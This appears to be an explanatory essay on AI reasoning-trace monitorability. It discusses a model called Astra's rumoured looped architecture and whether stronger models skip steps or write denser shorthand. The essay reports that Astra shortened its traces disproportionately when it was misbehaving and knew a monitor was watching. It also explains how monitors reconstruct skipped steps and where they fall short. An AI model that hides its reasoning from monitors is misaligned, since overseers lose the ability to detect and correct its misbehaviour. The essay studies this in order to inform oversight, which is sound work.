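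Press reports that Astra works this way are unconfirmed. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, traces them to *The Information*, which relied on an anonymous source with knowledge of the model's development. Raschka also treats the design as a rumour. Pachocki was replying to that story when he said that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and he did not deny in that reply that Astra uses loops. When Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred back to the same reply.

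If that figure is right, looping has replaced only a small part of what long traces do. A 5,000-token trace gives a model 5,000 sequential passes. A model twice as deep would still need at least 2,500 passes to run an equally long chain of operations. Hashim likewise infers that Astra must still write down much of its reasoning.

The longer-term worry is that developers will add more loops. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026) guesses that Astra has three or four, assuming that each loop is somewhat shallower than GPT-4 but at least half as deep. The limit of twice GPT-4's depth would allow four loops if each were half as deep as GPT-4, or three if each were two thirds as deep. Huginn, the deepest looped model in the academic literature, was trained with up to 32 loops and has been run with 64. Nobody has publicly shown that a frontier model can train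 well at such depths.

Pachocki also said that the decline in monitorability does not depend on architectural changes, and OpenAI researchers attribute Astra's decline mainly to its greater intelligence. OpenAI's study two months later found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a written trace. Pachocki's statement and this finding are compatible if the effect is small at Astra's depth, but outsiders cannot check this without knowing the design. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki co-authored the 2025 position paper that asked developers to evaluate and report how monitorable their models are.

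### Shorter traces or denser ones

A stronger forward pass could change a trace in two ways. The sentences might stay ordinary English but cover fewer of the steps, or the text itself might become dense. Take the problem of five cups and 100 swaps, and suppose that an order of the cups takes 20 tokens in a full sentence and 6 in shorthand. The table shows the deduction for length at 0.0001 per token:

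| What the model writes | Tokens | Length penalty | Orders a reader can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every order, in sentences | 2,000 | 0.20 | 100 |
| Every order, in shorthand | 600 | 0.06 | 100 |
| Every tenth order, in sentences | 200 | 0.02 | 10 |

A weak model that can handle only one swap at a time has to write out the order after each swap, so it can save tokens only by shortening its wording. A model that can reliably handle ten swaps in one pass saves more by leaving out intermediate orders. Switching to shorthand would then save it only another 0.014, compared with 0.14 for the weak model. Under the same length penalty, a stronger model may have less reason to abandon ordinary prose because it writes so little. Its trace is the easiest of the three to read, but also the least informative because it omits those intermediate orders.

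Astra seems to skip steps more than it uses dense language, based on what OpenAI has reported. Its traces were shorter than those of earlier models and contained less evidence of misbehaviour. This makes monitoring harder, since OpenAI found in December 2025 that longer traces are easier to monitor and that watching only a model's actions and outputs works far less well than reading its trace. Astra also shortened its traces disproportionately when it was misbehaving and knew that a monitor was reading them. Ability alone does not explain this, because the model could do the same tasks with or without a monitor.

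Astra is also much better at following instructions about its trace. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it complied 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. In March 2026, OpenAI had reported that reasoning models struggled to control their traces and became worse at it with more training after pretraining. Astra's control instead improved during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI has not yet established why the trend reversed.

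There is still a limit to how much reasoning Astra can leave out. OpenAI gave it mathematics problems to solve secretly alongside another task, and a monitor that could see all its text and actions caught it every time. When a problem was too long to solve without writing, Astra wrote the steps in a form the monitor could recognise. It evidently had no dense private code to use instead.

Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute anticipated. A capable monitor can compensate for some skipped steps. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers typically use one frontier model to monitor another, and such a monitor may be able to work out the missing orders of the cups. But it would be reconstructing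 how the problem can be solved, which is not evidence of how the other model solved it. This distinction matters a great deal when the missing step is a reason for doing something, though it matters little in the cup problem.

The densest passages in released models come from very long attempts. Claude Fable 5's card-puzzle notation, for example, appeared in attempts where the model had far too much to keep track of in a single pass. Better forward passes would shorten such attempts but not eliminate them, as long as developers keep setting longer tasks. The same model can therefore come to omit more steps on problems it finds easy and use dense language more often on problems that still take it thousands of tokens.
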